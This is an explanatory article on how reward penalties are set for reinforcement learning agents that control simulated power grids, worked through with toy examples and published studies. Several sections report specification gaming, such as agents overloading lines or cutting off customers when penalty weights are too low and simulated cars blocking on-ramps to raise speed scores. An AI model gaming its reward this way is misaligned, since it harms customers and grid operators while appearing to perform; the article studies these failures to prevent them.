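# Penalty-based rewards and specification gaming by reinforcement learning agents in grid control

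## How grid-control agents are trained and scored

An electric power grid carries electricity from power plants to customers over lines that meet at substations. High-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution networks deliver it to homes and businesses. The companies that run these networks, known as system operators, staff control rooms around the clock to monitor the flows and intervene when part of the network nears a limit. Wind and solar power make the flows harder to predict, which is one reason researchers have turned to reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. RTE, the French transmission operator, launched a competition for such agents in 2019 called Learning to Run a Power Network.

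The designer of a grid-control agent has to combine every goal, such as limiting fuel costs, overheated lines and power cuts, into a single number, the reward. If the designer combines them badly, the highest-scoring agent may behave in a way no operator would accept. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from simulators, including all the cases that follow. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that agents rarely learn on real equipment, and then mostly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

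### What an operator can change, and what must hold

Operators steer power flows indirectly because they cannot send power from a chosen plant to a chosen town. Power spreads over the available paths according to physical laws. When a line goes out of service, its flow shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them in turn.

The most familiar way to control a grid is to change plant output. An operator can redispatch, ordering one plant to produce more and another less, or curtail a wind or solar farm, ordering it to produce less than it could. Both cost money. Network switching costs almost nothing by comparison. The operator disconnects or reconnects a line, or rearranges the connections inside a substation so that it behaves as two separate junctions. Switching is difficult because there are so many options. In the larger test grids of *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues,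 2025), a single substation can have over 65,000 configurations.

Distribution operators also work with reactive power and with flexible demand, which comes from customers who have agreed to use less electricity or to use it later. Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Supplying or absorbing it changes the local voltage, and batteries and solar inverters can do both. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns these controls into simulated tasks. In one, an agent schedules 54 generators. In another, it decides how much demand to cut or postpone at six flexible loads. In a third, twelve agents share a network of batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads.

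*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three limits that operators must always respect when using these levers.

- **Line flows.** Each line has a thermal limit. Above it the line overheats and sags towards the ground, and operators or automatic equipment will often disconnect it to prevent lasting damage.
- **Served demand.** Generation has to match consumption at every moment. If it falls short, someone loses supply. Operators may disconnect some customers deliberately to save the rest, which is load shedding.
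- **Voltage.** Engineers state voltage per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, and keep it inside a band. One measure that Su and colleagues cite counts a violation as soon as a voltage strays more than 0.05 from 1.

In some simulators, the agent doesn't handle all three. Grid2Op, the simulator used in the French competition, handles voltage and the balance of supply and demand itself, so agents mostly manage line flows.

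### One small grid

Marchesini and colleagues explain the control problem with a toy grid of four substations, two generators and two loads. As an invented example, suppose one line in such a grid can carry 100 megawatts and currently carries 110.

The state is the information the agent receives at a given moment: the output of each generator, the demand at each load, and the flow on each line. The agent then picks an action, such as shifting output from the cheap plant to the expensive one, disconnecting some customers, or changing nothing. The simulator calculates the new flows, advances the clock by, say, five minutes, and returns the next state and a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on states. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of the simulator. In the benchmark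 by Marchesini and colleagues, an episode lasts a month, or about 8,600 steps. A simulated blackout ends the episode early, which is called termination.

Training does not maximise the plain sum of the rewards. It shrinks each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that the target is the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Van der Sar and colleagues train with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. For an agent that acts every five minutes, this gives a blackout 24 hours away about 5.5% of the weight of an immediate one.

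### The penalty reward

Most designers build the reward from an objective and a set of penalties. *RL2* (2024), a paper on energy management in distribution networks, has the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

reward = β·r − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N·c_N)

Here r is the objective at that step, for instance the negative of the operating cost, and β scales it. Each c measures one kind of violation, such as megawatts of overload, and each w is a penalty weight, the reward lost per unit of that violation.

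Suppose no switch relieves the overloaded line in the earlier example, and the agent has three choices. It can leave the line 10 megawatts over its limit. It can redispatch, which costs 300 and brings the flow down to 100. Or it can cut off 20 megawatts of customers, which also brings the flow down (and saves some fuel, ignored here). The objective is minus the redispatch cost. The table gives the score of each choice under three pairs of weights. The first weight applies to each megawatt of overload and the second to each megawatt of lost demand.

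| Choice | Weights 10 and 100 | Weights 50 and 100 | Weights 50 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overload | −100 | −500 | −500 |
| Redispatch | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Cut off 20 MW of customers | −2,000 | −2,000 | −100 |

Every column describes the same grid with different weights. As the weights change, the best-scoring choice goes from tolerating the overload, to paying for redispatch, to blacking out customers whom an available plant could serve. The weight needed to make an agent comply depends on the cost of complying, which engineers can calculate for some grid problems.

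Published rewards are more complicated than this. According to van der Sar and colleagues' reconstruction, the third-place entry in one of the 2020 competitions gave each line up to 1 point for spare capacity, subtracted 50 times the fraction by which a flow exceeded its limit, and replaced the total with −200 if the grid went down. A line at 110% of its limit therefore reduced the reward by 5 points, cancelling the points from five idle lines. Marchesini and colleagues add three weighted terms: a bonus for each step survived, a term for line margins that becomes negative when lines are overloaded, and a penalty for redispatch costs and energy losses.

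In an ordinary optimisation problem, an engineer writes limits as explicit constraints. The standard formal problem in reinforcement learning consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a discount factor, and none of these marks an outcome as forbidden. Adding a penalty to the reward discourages the agent from breaking a limit without any change to the learning algorithm, which is most of its appeal. Su and colleagues describe the drawbacks. The agent may ignore the limit if the penalty's weight is too low, or become overly cautious and stop exploring if it is too high. Even with a weight in between, the policy may hover around the limit and occasionally cross it, because training improves only the total reward.

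A variant called the constrained Markov decision process keeps limits separate from the reward, with a running total and a cap for each kind of violation. Pan and colleagues set up all their tasks this way. Their generator-scheduling agent, for example, earns minus the operating cost, while the simulator records overloads and shortfalls of reserve capacity separately. The most common training method for such problems uses an adaptive penalty, a weight that rises while the agent violates the limit and falls once it complies. The agent is therefore still trained on a weighted sum of reward and violations, but nobody has to guess the weight in advance.

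It is unclear how much this helps in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints and weights. Marchesini and colleagues tried an adaptive penalty with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, on their smallest grid. The agents failed to control the grid and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without any constraint. The researchers guess that the constrained problem was harder to optimise.

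### What counts as specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions for the same environment: the proxy, which the designers wrote down, and the true reward, which would capture what they want. Write J(π) for the discounted total that a policy π earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there is a pair of policies π and π′ such that

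J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the score but makes the outcome worse. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen. In the toy grid, the weights 50 and 5 produce a hackable reward, with redispatch as π and cutting off customers as π′.

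The definition of hackability is too strict to be much use for judging a particular agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, the only unhackable rewards are trivial cases, such as a constant reward or one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Practically any penalty reward for a grid is therefore hackable in this sense, whether or not an agent ever exploits it.

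Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more usable threshold for reward hacking. They start from a base policy, a reasonable existing way of doing the job, and require the proxy and true rewards to be correlated in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic flowing freely on the motorway but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under a policy modelled on ordinary human driving.

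*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints. If the reward is flawed, the agent follows the rules but the scoring is at fault, so the designers need to revise the score. If the environment is flawed, the scoring may be reasonable, but the agent finds a glitch or omission that lets it skip the task, so the designers need to fix the simulator. Dharna, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, and grid control provides an example. The simulator that Marchesini and colleagues use disconnects a line after it has been overloaded for more than two steps. A disconnected line carries no flow, so a cost that counted only overloads would drop to zero for that line as soon as it tripped. Marchesini and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting lines the simulator has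 disconnected. The problem could be seen as a fault in either the score or the simulator's rule, and fixing either would solve it.

### Telling gaming from other failures

When an agent in a grid simulator does something plainly bad, there are three possible explanations.

1. **Misspecified reward.** The best-scoring policy under the written reward is itself bad.
2. **Failed training.** The written reward gives its top score to a good policy, but training got stuck before reaching it.
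3. **Infeasible limits.** No available action could have met every limit at once, so something had to give.

An agent's behaviour is gaming only if it exploits a misspecified reward or a simulator rule. If training failed, the behaviour reflects poor learning. If the limits could not all be met, the agent made a trade-off, and what matters is whether an operator would have made the same one.

An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether its reward is badly specified or it has explored too little. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows this on a board of 25 squares, where an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal eight moves away and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. When Jueng changed the pit's value to +5, the agent learned to dive into pits because it had explored too little. The best policy was still to walk to the goal, since with a discount factor of 0.95 the goal is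 worth about 6.4 points from the start and the nearest pit about 4.0. At +20, the agent also dives into pits, but this is the best policy because the nearest pit is worth nearly 17 points.

Jueng could compute the best policy exactly on a board that small, but this is seldom possible on a grid. The practical substitute is to run a sensible baseline through the same episodes and score it with the same reward. Van der Sar and colleagues describe two common baselines: an agent that never acts, and a greedy agent that simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one with the lowest maximum line loading. If a bad policy outscores a baseline that runs the grid acceptably, this suggests the reward is misspecified, although some third policy might be both safe and higher-scoring than either. If the baseline outscores the trained agent, training fell short, even if the reward is also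 flawed.

By this test, some results from Marchesini and colleagues look like failed training. On their grid of 14 substations, PPO agents that switched lines and substations kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average. Adding a rule to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit raised this survival rate to 99%. For DQN, another standard algorithm, the same rule raised it from 7% to 86%. The rule does not change the reward, so much better policies were already available to the agents. Some doubt remains because these figures measure survival rather than reward, but the reward included a survival bonus, so policies that let the grid collapse are unlikely to have earned more.

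Infeasible limits need a different check. Evaluators have to find out whether any controller could have complied, either by trying every action in the simulator or by running a conventional optimiser on the same grid state. In the toy grid, if the expensive plant were already at full output and no switch helped, the controller would have to accept an overload or cut off customers, whatever the reward weights.

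These checks all require records of more than the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward, since the typical symptom of reward hacking is that the reward rises while those measures do not. Grid research also needs separate measures because nearly every team writes its own reward, so average scores from different papers are not comparable. Van der Sar and colleagues instead report physical results, including the share of steps survived and the share of steps with an overload. They added the overload figure to distinguish agents with similar survival. Survival also doesn't reflect the cost of the agent's actions, so they recommend reporting redispatch and curtailment costs alongside it.

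Designers can also test a reward before they train an agent on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a certain middling outcome with a gamble between a good and a bad one, and calculates how likely the good outcome must be for the two options to score the same. For self-driving cars, this gives the number of kilometres per collision at which driving scores the same as leaving the car parked. The same calculation works for a grid. Suppose redispatch always brings a penalty of 300, while doing nothing brings no penalty unless it leads to a blackout, which brings a penalty of 30,000. The two options score the same on average when the chance of a blackout is 1 in 100 per step. With 288 five-minute steps in a day, an agent trained on that reward could accept a risk equivalent to nearly three blackouts a day.

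## How large a penalty must be in optimal power flow

For one family of grid problems, designers can check whether a penalty is large enough, because conventional software calculates the right answer for comparison. Optimal power flow is the task of choosing plant outputs and other grid settings at the lowest cost that keeps every flow and voltage within its limits. Wolgast (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, writes the general form as

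minimise J(u, x), subject to g(u, x) = 0 and h(u, x) ≤ 0

Here J is the cost, u the settings the operator controls, and x the variables it cannot set directly. The equations g describe how power flows through the network, and the inequalities h express the limits on lines, voltages and plants.

Conventional solvers slow down on the more complicated variants of optimal power flow. Real-time operation needs quick solutions and some studies need millions of them, so researchers train neural networks to produce the settings directly. In the simplest reinforcement learning version, the agent observes the state of the grid, sets the plants once and receives a reward. The episode then ends, so the discount factor has no effect. *A New Perspective on Optimal Power Flow* (2026) describes a conventional numerical method that also moves the inequality limits into the objective, with three penalty coefficients.

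### The price of one more megawatt

Suppose customers need 150 megawatts for an hour. Plant A charges 20 euros per megawatt-hour but sits behind a line that can carry 100 megawatts. Plant B charges 50 euros and sits beside the customers. If the line carries x megawatts, the bill for the hour is

20x + 50(150 − x) = 7,500 − 30x

Shifting one megawatt of generation from B to A saves 30 euros. The cheapest dispatch within the line's limit takes 100 megawatts from A and 50 from B, and costs 4,500 euros. Taking all 150 from A would cost 3,000 euros but overload the line by 50 megawatts.

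Now replace the limit with a linear penalty of w euros for each megawatt of overload. With an overload of v megawatts, anywhere from 0 to 50, the reward is

−4,500 + 30v − wv = −4,500 + (30 − w)v

At w = 20, each megawatt of overload adds 10 to the reward, so the best-scoring dispatch overloads the line by the full 50 MW. At w = 40, each one subtracts 10, so the best-scoring dispatch stays at the limit. The best choice switches at w = 30, where every overload ties with compliance, so no weight makes a moderate overload the single best choice.

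The 30 euros are the line's shadow price, the cost saved by relaxing the limit by one unit. Raising the limit to 101 megawatts would cut the bill to 4,470 euros. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* gives the same definition for real electricity markets, where shadow prices feed into what customers pay. Conventional solvers return each limit's shadow price along with the solution, so a designer who can solve the problem for a given grid state also gets the smallest adequate linear penalty weight for that state.

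An agent trained with w = 20 that runs the line at 150% of its limit has learned the optimal policy for its reward. It is gaming the reward, and more training would only make it overload the line more consistently.

### Quadratic penalties and flat fines

Many designers prefer a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, wv², because it punishes large overloads much more than small ones. In the example, the reward becomes −4,500 + 30v − wv². With w = 1, the first megawatt of overload costs 1 and saves 30. The fifteenth costs a further 29, still slightly less than it saves, and the sixteenth costs 31. The best overload is 15 megawatts. For any weight of at least 0.3, the best overload is

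v = 15/w

Raising the weight to 10 shrinks the overload to 1.5 megawatts, and raising it to 100 shrinks it to 0.15, but no finite weight removes it, because the penalty is flat at the limit. A small enough violation adds almost no penalty, while the saving per megawatt stays at 30. A linear penalty has a kink at the limit, so it rises by the full w per megawatt as soon as the limit is exceeded. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states more generally that smooth penalties such as quadratic ones typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink can match it at a finite weight, under additional conditions.

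Whether the leftover violation matters depends on the limit. A line with a limit of 100 megawatts is in no danger at 100.15, and the designer could set the limit in the reward slightly below the real one. But an evaluation that classifies every solution as valid or invalid would count 100.15 megawatts as a failure each time.

A flat fine is the same for any overload. Suppose it is 1,000 euros per overloaded line, and each megawatt of overload saves 30 euros. An overload of 10 megawatts saves 300 euros, which is less than the fine, but an overload of 50 megawatts saves 1,500. The break-even point is about 33 megawatts, so the agent will respect the limit when demand is 130 megawatts and break it by a wide margin when demand is 150. To prevent this, the fine has to exceed the saving from the largest overload the agent could cause, here 1,500 euros, while a linear weight only has to exceed the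 saving from one megawatt.

| Penalty for an overload of v megawatts | Best-scoring overload | Gain over staying at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20v | 50 MW | 500 |
| 40v | None | None |
| v² | 15 MW | 225 |
| 100v² | 0.15 MW | 2.25 |
| Flat 1,000 | 50 MW | 500 |
| Flat 1,000 plus v² | None | None |

The last row combines a fixed penalty with a quadratic one. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, uses a similar combination in a task where an agent adds generators to regions. If the agent requests more than a region may hold, the penalty is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the squared excess. In the two-plant example, the best overload under the quadratic part alone is 15 megawatts, for a net gain of 225. The fixed part is larger than that gain, so no overload is worthwhile.

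The fine makes meeting the limit the highest-reward choice, but an agent that learns by small adjustments may never find it. Starting from a 40-megawatt overload, the agent gains reward by cutting back until the overload reaches 15 megawatts. Each further cut then lowers the reward, until the overload reaches zero and the fine no longer applies. The agent can therefore settle at 15 megawatts, although operating at the limit scores 775 points higher. The plain quadratic penalty produces the same overload, but in this case the cause is the training rather than the reward.

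### What moves the threshold

The shadow price of 30 euros applies only to one hour on one grid. If demand falls to 90 megawatts, the line's limit no longer binds and its shadow price is zero. If more expensive fuel raises plant B's price to 80 euros, the shadow price doubles to 60, and a weight of 40 that was high enough the day before now makes overloading optimal. A fixed linear weight has to exceed the highest shadow price in any state the agent will face.

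The size of the penalty needed also depends on the shape of the network. In the example, moving one megawatt of generation from A to B takes a full megawatt off the line. In a meshed grid, power spreads over parallel paths, so the same move might relieve the line by only a quarter of a megawatt. Relief then costs 120 euros per megawatt, although the plants' prices have not changed.

The units of a penalty can hide whether it is large enough. *Look-Ahead AC Optimal Power Flow* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) subtracts five separately weighted linear penalties from an agent's reward. Two are for plants' active and reactive output, one is for how fast plants change output, one is for line flows and one is for voltages. The paper measures line overloads as a fraction of the line's limit. On a 100-megawatt line, one megawatt of overload is 0.01, so matching a shadow price of 30 per megawatt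 takes a weight of 3,000. On a 500-megawatt line, it is 0.002, and matching the same shadow price takes a weight of 15,000. A single weight for all lines therefore penalizes each megawatt of overload least on the largest lines. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) uses adaptive penalties to tune a separate price for each constraint.

Operators face a similar choice in their market software, which uses conventional optimisation. PJM (2022), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, sets a default penalty factor of $2,000 per megawatt-hour for its internal lines because it could historically control most constraints for less. PJM defines the factor as the most it is willing to pay for relief. When relief costs more, the software accepts the overload because of a limit people set in advance, so the overload is a trade-off in the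 sense used for agents as well. According to PJM's guidelines for adjusting the factor, this can happen, for example, when the plant it needs has little effect on the line and energy prices have risen.

A larger penalty is not always better, even there. The tariff in PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* sets a much higher default, $30,000, for the day-ahead market. In January 2026 PJM lowered this to $2,000 for a list of constraints that made it hard to reach valid solutions (PJM, 2026). PJM's factor can also apply when a line is short of capacity and no alternative plant can help, and then no penalty weight can relieve the line. In *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (Justia, 2023), a US appeals court allowed the federal regulator to suspend the factor in one congested area, Virginia's Northern Neck.

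### Why not choose an enormous weight

For an exact solver of the two-plant problem, any linear weight above 30 gives the right answer, so 10,000 is as good as 40, and safer. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a learned policy, because a learned policy is imprecise.

Suppose the agent misses its target flow by up to 10 megawatts in either direction, with every error equally likely. It can aim below the limit to allow for this. Each megawatt of safety margin gives up 30 euros of savings, and it reduces the expected penalty by w times the chance of an overload. The margin that scores best is the one at which these are equal, so that

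chance of an overload = 30/w

At w = 40, just above the threshold, the best-scoring agent aims at 105 megawatts and overloads the line three hours in four. At w = 300, it aims at 92 megawatts and overloads the line one hour in ten. At w = 3,000, it aims at 90.2 megawatts and overloads the line one hour in a hundred, but its safety margin costs 294 euros an hour. The shadow price is therefore only a lower bound on the weight a learned policy needs. How far the weight should exceed that bound depends on how accurate the agent is and how often the operator can tolerate an overload.

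Very large weights also make learning harder. With w = 10,000, an untrained agent that picks plant A's output at random between 0 and 150 megawatts overloads the line a third of the time, by 25 megawatts on average, for an average penalty of 250,000. Among the choices that respect the limit, the cheapest and most expensive dispatches differ by 3,000. Many algorithms train one network to predict the reward of an action and a second to choose actions with high predicted rewards. A 2% error in predicting a typical penalty is 5,000, which is more than the agent could gain by dispatching the plants well. Training the first network therefore mostly reduces its errors on violations, and the second gets little information about cost. *CSPO* states more generally that large coefficients make the training updates noisier.

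### Adding a penalty or replacing the objective

Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, tested how much the form of the reward matters in practice. Earlier researchers had not settled on one. Of nine earlier publications that the two compared, five added a penalty to the cost, three withheld any credit for low cost until the agent met every limit, and one had no conventional reward function. Wolgast and Nieße call the first approach Summation:

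R = −J − P

where P is the weighted sum of violations, as in the two-plant example with its linear penalty. The second approach, Replacement, uses a different formula depending on whether the resulting grid state is valid:

R = −J + k if every limit holds, and R = −P otherwise

The offset k is there because costs are usually positive. Without it, a valid state that costs 4,500 euros scores −4,500, while an invalid state with a small violation scores close to zero. Wolgast and Nieße tried two ways of setting k, both based on a sample of 1,000 random grid states and random actions. One uses the worst cost in the sample, and the other uses the mean.

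In the two-plant example, random outputs of plant A between 0 and 150 megawatts give a mean cost of 5,250 euros and a worst cost of 7,500 euros. The table shows the scores of three dispatches with each of these costs as the offset and with a smaller offset, using a penalty of 100 per megawatt of overload.

| Output of plant A | Cost | k = 4,000 | k = 5,250 (mean) | k = 7,500 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
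| 100 MW, the cheapest valid dispatch | 4,500 | −500 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 50 MW, valid but wasteful | 6,000 | −2,000 | −750 | 1,500 |
| 101 MW, an overload of 1 MW | 4,470 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

With k = 4,000, the overload scores higher than any valid dispatch, so the agent would learn to exceed the limit slightly. Changing the penalty weight cannot fix this, because a smaller overload always has a smaller penalty. With the mean as the offset, the right dispatch scores highest, but the overload still scores higher than the wasteful dispatch. Only the worst-case offset ranks every valid dispatch above every invalid one.

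The mean offset can also fail when demand changes. If demand rises to 200 megawatts, the cheapest valid dispatch costs 7,000 euros and scores −1,750 with the same offset of 5,250, while an overload of 1 megawatt still scores −100. A reward that favors a valid dispatch at average demand can thus make it optimal to overload the line when demand is high, which is when the line matters most. The worst-case offset avoids this but makes the reward drop sharply at the limit, from 3,000 to around zero in the table, and Wolgast and Nieße expected that this might cause trouble in training.

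The researchers trained agents on two simulated problems built from the same benchmark collection of German-style networks and compared them with a conventional solver. In the first, an agent sets the reactive power of five generators in a low-voltage grid with 59 nodes to reduce losses and reactive-power costs. In the second, which is closer to the two-plant example, it sets the output of 42 generators in a high-voltage grid with 372 nodes to minimise generation cost. The Summation reward used a penalty factor of 500 in the first problem and 10,000 in the second, and a variant used factors ten times as large. They ran each set-up ten times with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a two-network algorithm of the kind described above. They counted the share of test states in which the agent broke a limit, and measured cost errors only on the remaining states so that no agent could improve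 its cost figure by breaking limits.

Before training, they also tried 1,000 random actions on each problem and measured the correlation between cost and violations. It was +0.78 in the voltage problem, so cheap actions were usually valid. In the dispatch problem it was −0.42, so cheaper actions tended to break limits.

In both problems, the variants that broke fewer limits had larger cost errors. Summation with the lower weight came closest to the solver's cost but broke limits most often, with 1.19% of its solutions invalid in the voltage problem. Replacement with the worst-case offset had the highest cost and was generally the safest, but in two of its ten runs on the dispatch problem, training failed and the agents broke a limit in 26% and 69% of test states. Because that offset is designed to rank valid states above invalid ones, these two agents are better described as having failed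 to learn than as having gamed the reward.

Between the extremes, the better form depended on the problem. For voltage control, Summation with the higher weight beat Replacement with the mean offset on both cost and validity. For dispatch, the two were nearly equal in validity, with 0.126% and 0.097% of solutions invalid, but Replacement was clearly cheaper and varied less between runs. Wolgast and Nieße argue that when cost and limits conflict, a weighted sum pushes the agent to sacrifice whichever counts for less, while under Replacement the agent learns to meet the limits first and then reduce cost. When the two agree, the agent only loses useful feedback about cost under Replacement. They recommend trying both, starting with Summation, which also suits cases where small violations are tolerable.

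The dispatch results allow a rough check of the 30/w rule. With a penalty factor of 10,000, agents that also received line loadings and voltages as inputs broke a limit in a median of 1.24% of test states. With a factor of 100,000 and without those inputs, the share was 0.126%. Violations fell to about a tenth when the factor was ten times larger, as the rule predicts if an agent's errors stay the same size. One comparison between slightly different agents is weak evidence, but it suggests that the violations come from imprecision near the limits rather than a learned policy of overloading. An agent that earned more reward by violating limits would do so whenever a limit restricted it, which should produce violations in far more than 1% of test states unless limits rarely bind in the test data.

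### Letting a search choose the reward

Wolgast and Nieße gave no recommendation for the weight itself. The 2025 study handed the choice to an automated search, which tried 100 designs for each of five optimal power flow problems and trained three agents on every design. The search looked for designs that did well on two measures: the number of valid solutions compared with a conventional solver, and the average cost error. It varied 15 features of the training set-up, including the data and the agent's inputs, and five of these define the reward:

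R = (1 − β)·Ĵ + β·P̂

The penalty weight β sets the balance between the cost term Ĵ and the penalty term P̂. A second parameter, ψ, is the share of the cost that still counts when the state is invalid. The third and fourth are a fixed bonus for a valid state and a fixed extra penalty for an invalid one. With ψ = 1 and no bonus or extra penalty, the formula becomes Summation. With ψ = 0 and a bonus, it becomes Replacement. The search could also pick any point between the two.

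The fifth parameter is whether to subtract the cost of the starting dispatch, before the agent acts. In the two-plant example, a rise in demand from 150 to 200 megawatts adds 2,500 euros to the bill whatever the agent does, which is large compared with the 30 euros per megawatt that it controls. If plant A starts at 75 megawatts, the best valid dispatch is 750 euros cheaper than the starting point at either level of demand. Subtracting the starting cost therefore removes the variation with demand that caused problems for the fixed offset k.

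Because the study rescales cost and penalty to a common spread, β is not a price per megawatt, and the same β can be strict on one grid and lax on another. Suppose the random outputs of plant A set the scale for the Summation form. The cost then has a standard deviation of 1,299 euros and the overload one of 14.4 megawatts, so β corresponds to a linear weight of

90 × β/(1 − β) euros per megawatt

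The penalty weight reaches the threshold of 30 at β = 0.25. A designer might choose β = 0.1 because it sounds cautious, but the weight would then be only 10 and the line would be badly overloaded.

For two of the problems, Wolgast averaged the five best designs and trained new agents on the averaged design. The manual baseline in the table is the earlier study's recommended design with the best of five penalty weights.

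| Reward parameter | Search range | Manual baseline | Economic dispatch | Voltage control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight β | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.5 for dispatch, 0.1 for voltage | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Share of cost that counts in invalid states, ψ | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Bonus for a valid state | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Extra penalty for an invalid state | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Cost relative to the starting dispatch | Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes |

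The chosen weights are close to the best manual ones, so the weight probably explains little of the improvement. The bonuses of 0.88 and 0.97 don't show much either, because they lie near the middle of the range, where an average of five arbitrary values would also tend to fall. In statistical tests across all five problems, subtracting the starting cost helped on almost every measure. A higher β reduced violations and raised costs, as expected. Most of the 15 features had no detectable effect.

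The searched designs matched or beat the manual ones on all five problems. On economic dispatch they won outright, most clearly against manual designs with low penalty weights. On load shedding, in which an agent disconnects customers at the lowest total price to respect the limits, the manual designs did badly at respecting the limits at almost every weight from 0.1 to 0.9. Some searched designs beat the conventional solver on validity by 7%, which is possible because such solvers sometimes fail to find a valid solution. Wolgast attributes the difference between searched and manual designs mainly to training data, since the better designs included more randomly generated grid states. Raising the penalty in response to the manual agents' violations would therefore have missed the main cause.

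In a final check, Wolgast retrained the chosen designs for 500,000 steps, up from 40,000 during the search, and tested them on data not used in the search. With DDPG, the algorithm used in the search, they beat the manual baseline on both measures for both problems. The results were mixed with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, which shows a weakness in the method. On voltage control, several SAC runs produced unusually many invalid solutions. On economic dispatch, the SAC agents met the limits almost perfectly but had the highest cost error of the four combinations of algorithm and design.

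The same reward, with the same β of 0.54, produced a balanced policy with one algorithm and a very cautious one with another. Wolgast compares this to overfitting and leaves the cause open. One possible reason is that SAC trains a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, and random variation near a limit makes a wide safety margin worthwhile, as in the calculation with 10-megawatt errors. Whatever the cause, a weight tuned for one algorithm needs testing again with another, and a search of this kind takes 300 training runs per problem.

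### Violations that a larger weight did not remove

Hou (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Distribution Networks Operation*, a doctoral thesis at TU Delft, varied the penalty weight in a small energy system with three generators, a battery, solar panels and a connection to the main grid. Every hour the agent sets the generators and the battery. The main grid covers any mismatch between supply and demand, but only up to 30 kilowatts. The reward is

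−0.01 × operating cost − σ₂ × remaining imbalance in kilowatts

and Hou trained agents with σ₂ at 20, 50 and 100. Larger values eliminated the imbalance faster and had no apparent effect on how quickly the operating cost settled. With smaller values the cost settled sooner and the imbalance lagged behind.

The threshold calculation helps explain why the sweep mainly changed the speed of learning. Dividing σ₂ by 0.01 converts it into money, so the smallest setting penalizes each kilowatt of imbalance by $2,000. The most expensive generator costs about $16 for one more kilowatt at full output, so leaving a kilowatt of demand unserved saves at most around $16 and costs at least 125 times as much. All three weights are therefore far above the level at which an imbalance could be profitable.

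The trained agents still left supply and demand unbalanced. At the end of training with σ₂ = 20, the average imbalance was about 65 kilowatts for DDPG, 65 for PPO, 304 for TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and 807 for SAC. This cannot be gaming, because the reward penalises imbalance so heavily. Infeasible limits don't explain it either, because Hou's own method kept supply and demand exactly balanced on 30 test days. Its average cost error was 13.7% relative to an optimiser that knew the future, while DDPG, TD3 and PPO had errors of 31.5% to 52.4% and still left imbalances.

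Hou's method trains with the same penalty but does not rely on it afterwards. It converts the network that predicts rewards into a set of equations and inequalities, adds the balance between supply and demand as a hard constraint, and uses a conventional solver to pick the action with the highest predicted reward. Running it over the test took 17 seconds, compared with four to five for the other agents. To guarantee the balance, the solver needs the constraint in explicit form, which a penalty does not require. The penalty weight still has to be tuned, because only the penalty steers the agent towards a balanced system during training.

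## Overloaded lines in a cost-driven transmission scheduler

Hou's agents broke limits even though their reward heavily penalised every violation. The transmission agent in PowerZooJax is a useful contrast because it trained with no penalty.

In 2026, Pan and colleagues released PowerZooJax, a common set of test problems for grid-control agents. Its five tasks are bidding in an electricity market, running a transmission grid, managing flexible demand, coordinating batteries and solar inverters, and powering a data centre. Most earlier grid simulators run on an ordinary processor while the agent trains on a graphics chip. PowerZooJax runs both on the graphics chip, which cuts training time for the transmission task from about three hours to under nine minutes.

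### The scheduling task

In the transmission task, one agent runs a grid for a day in 48 half-hour steps. The grid is a standard test network with 118 buses (connection points), 186 lines and 54 thermal power plants. Demand follows real figures for Great Britain, minus wind and solar output. The training data run from April to December 2025 and the test data from January to March 2026.

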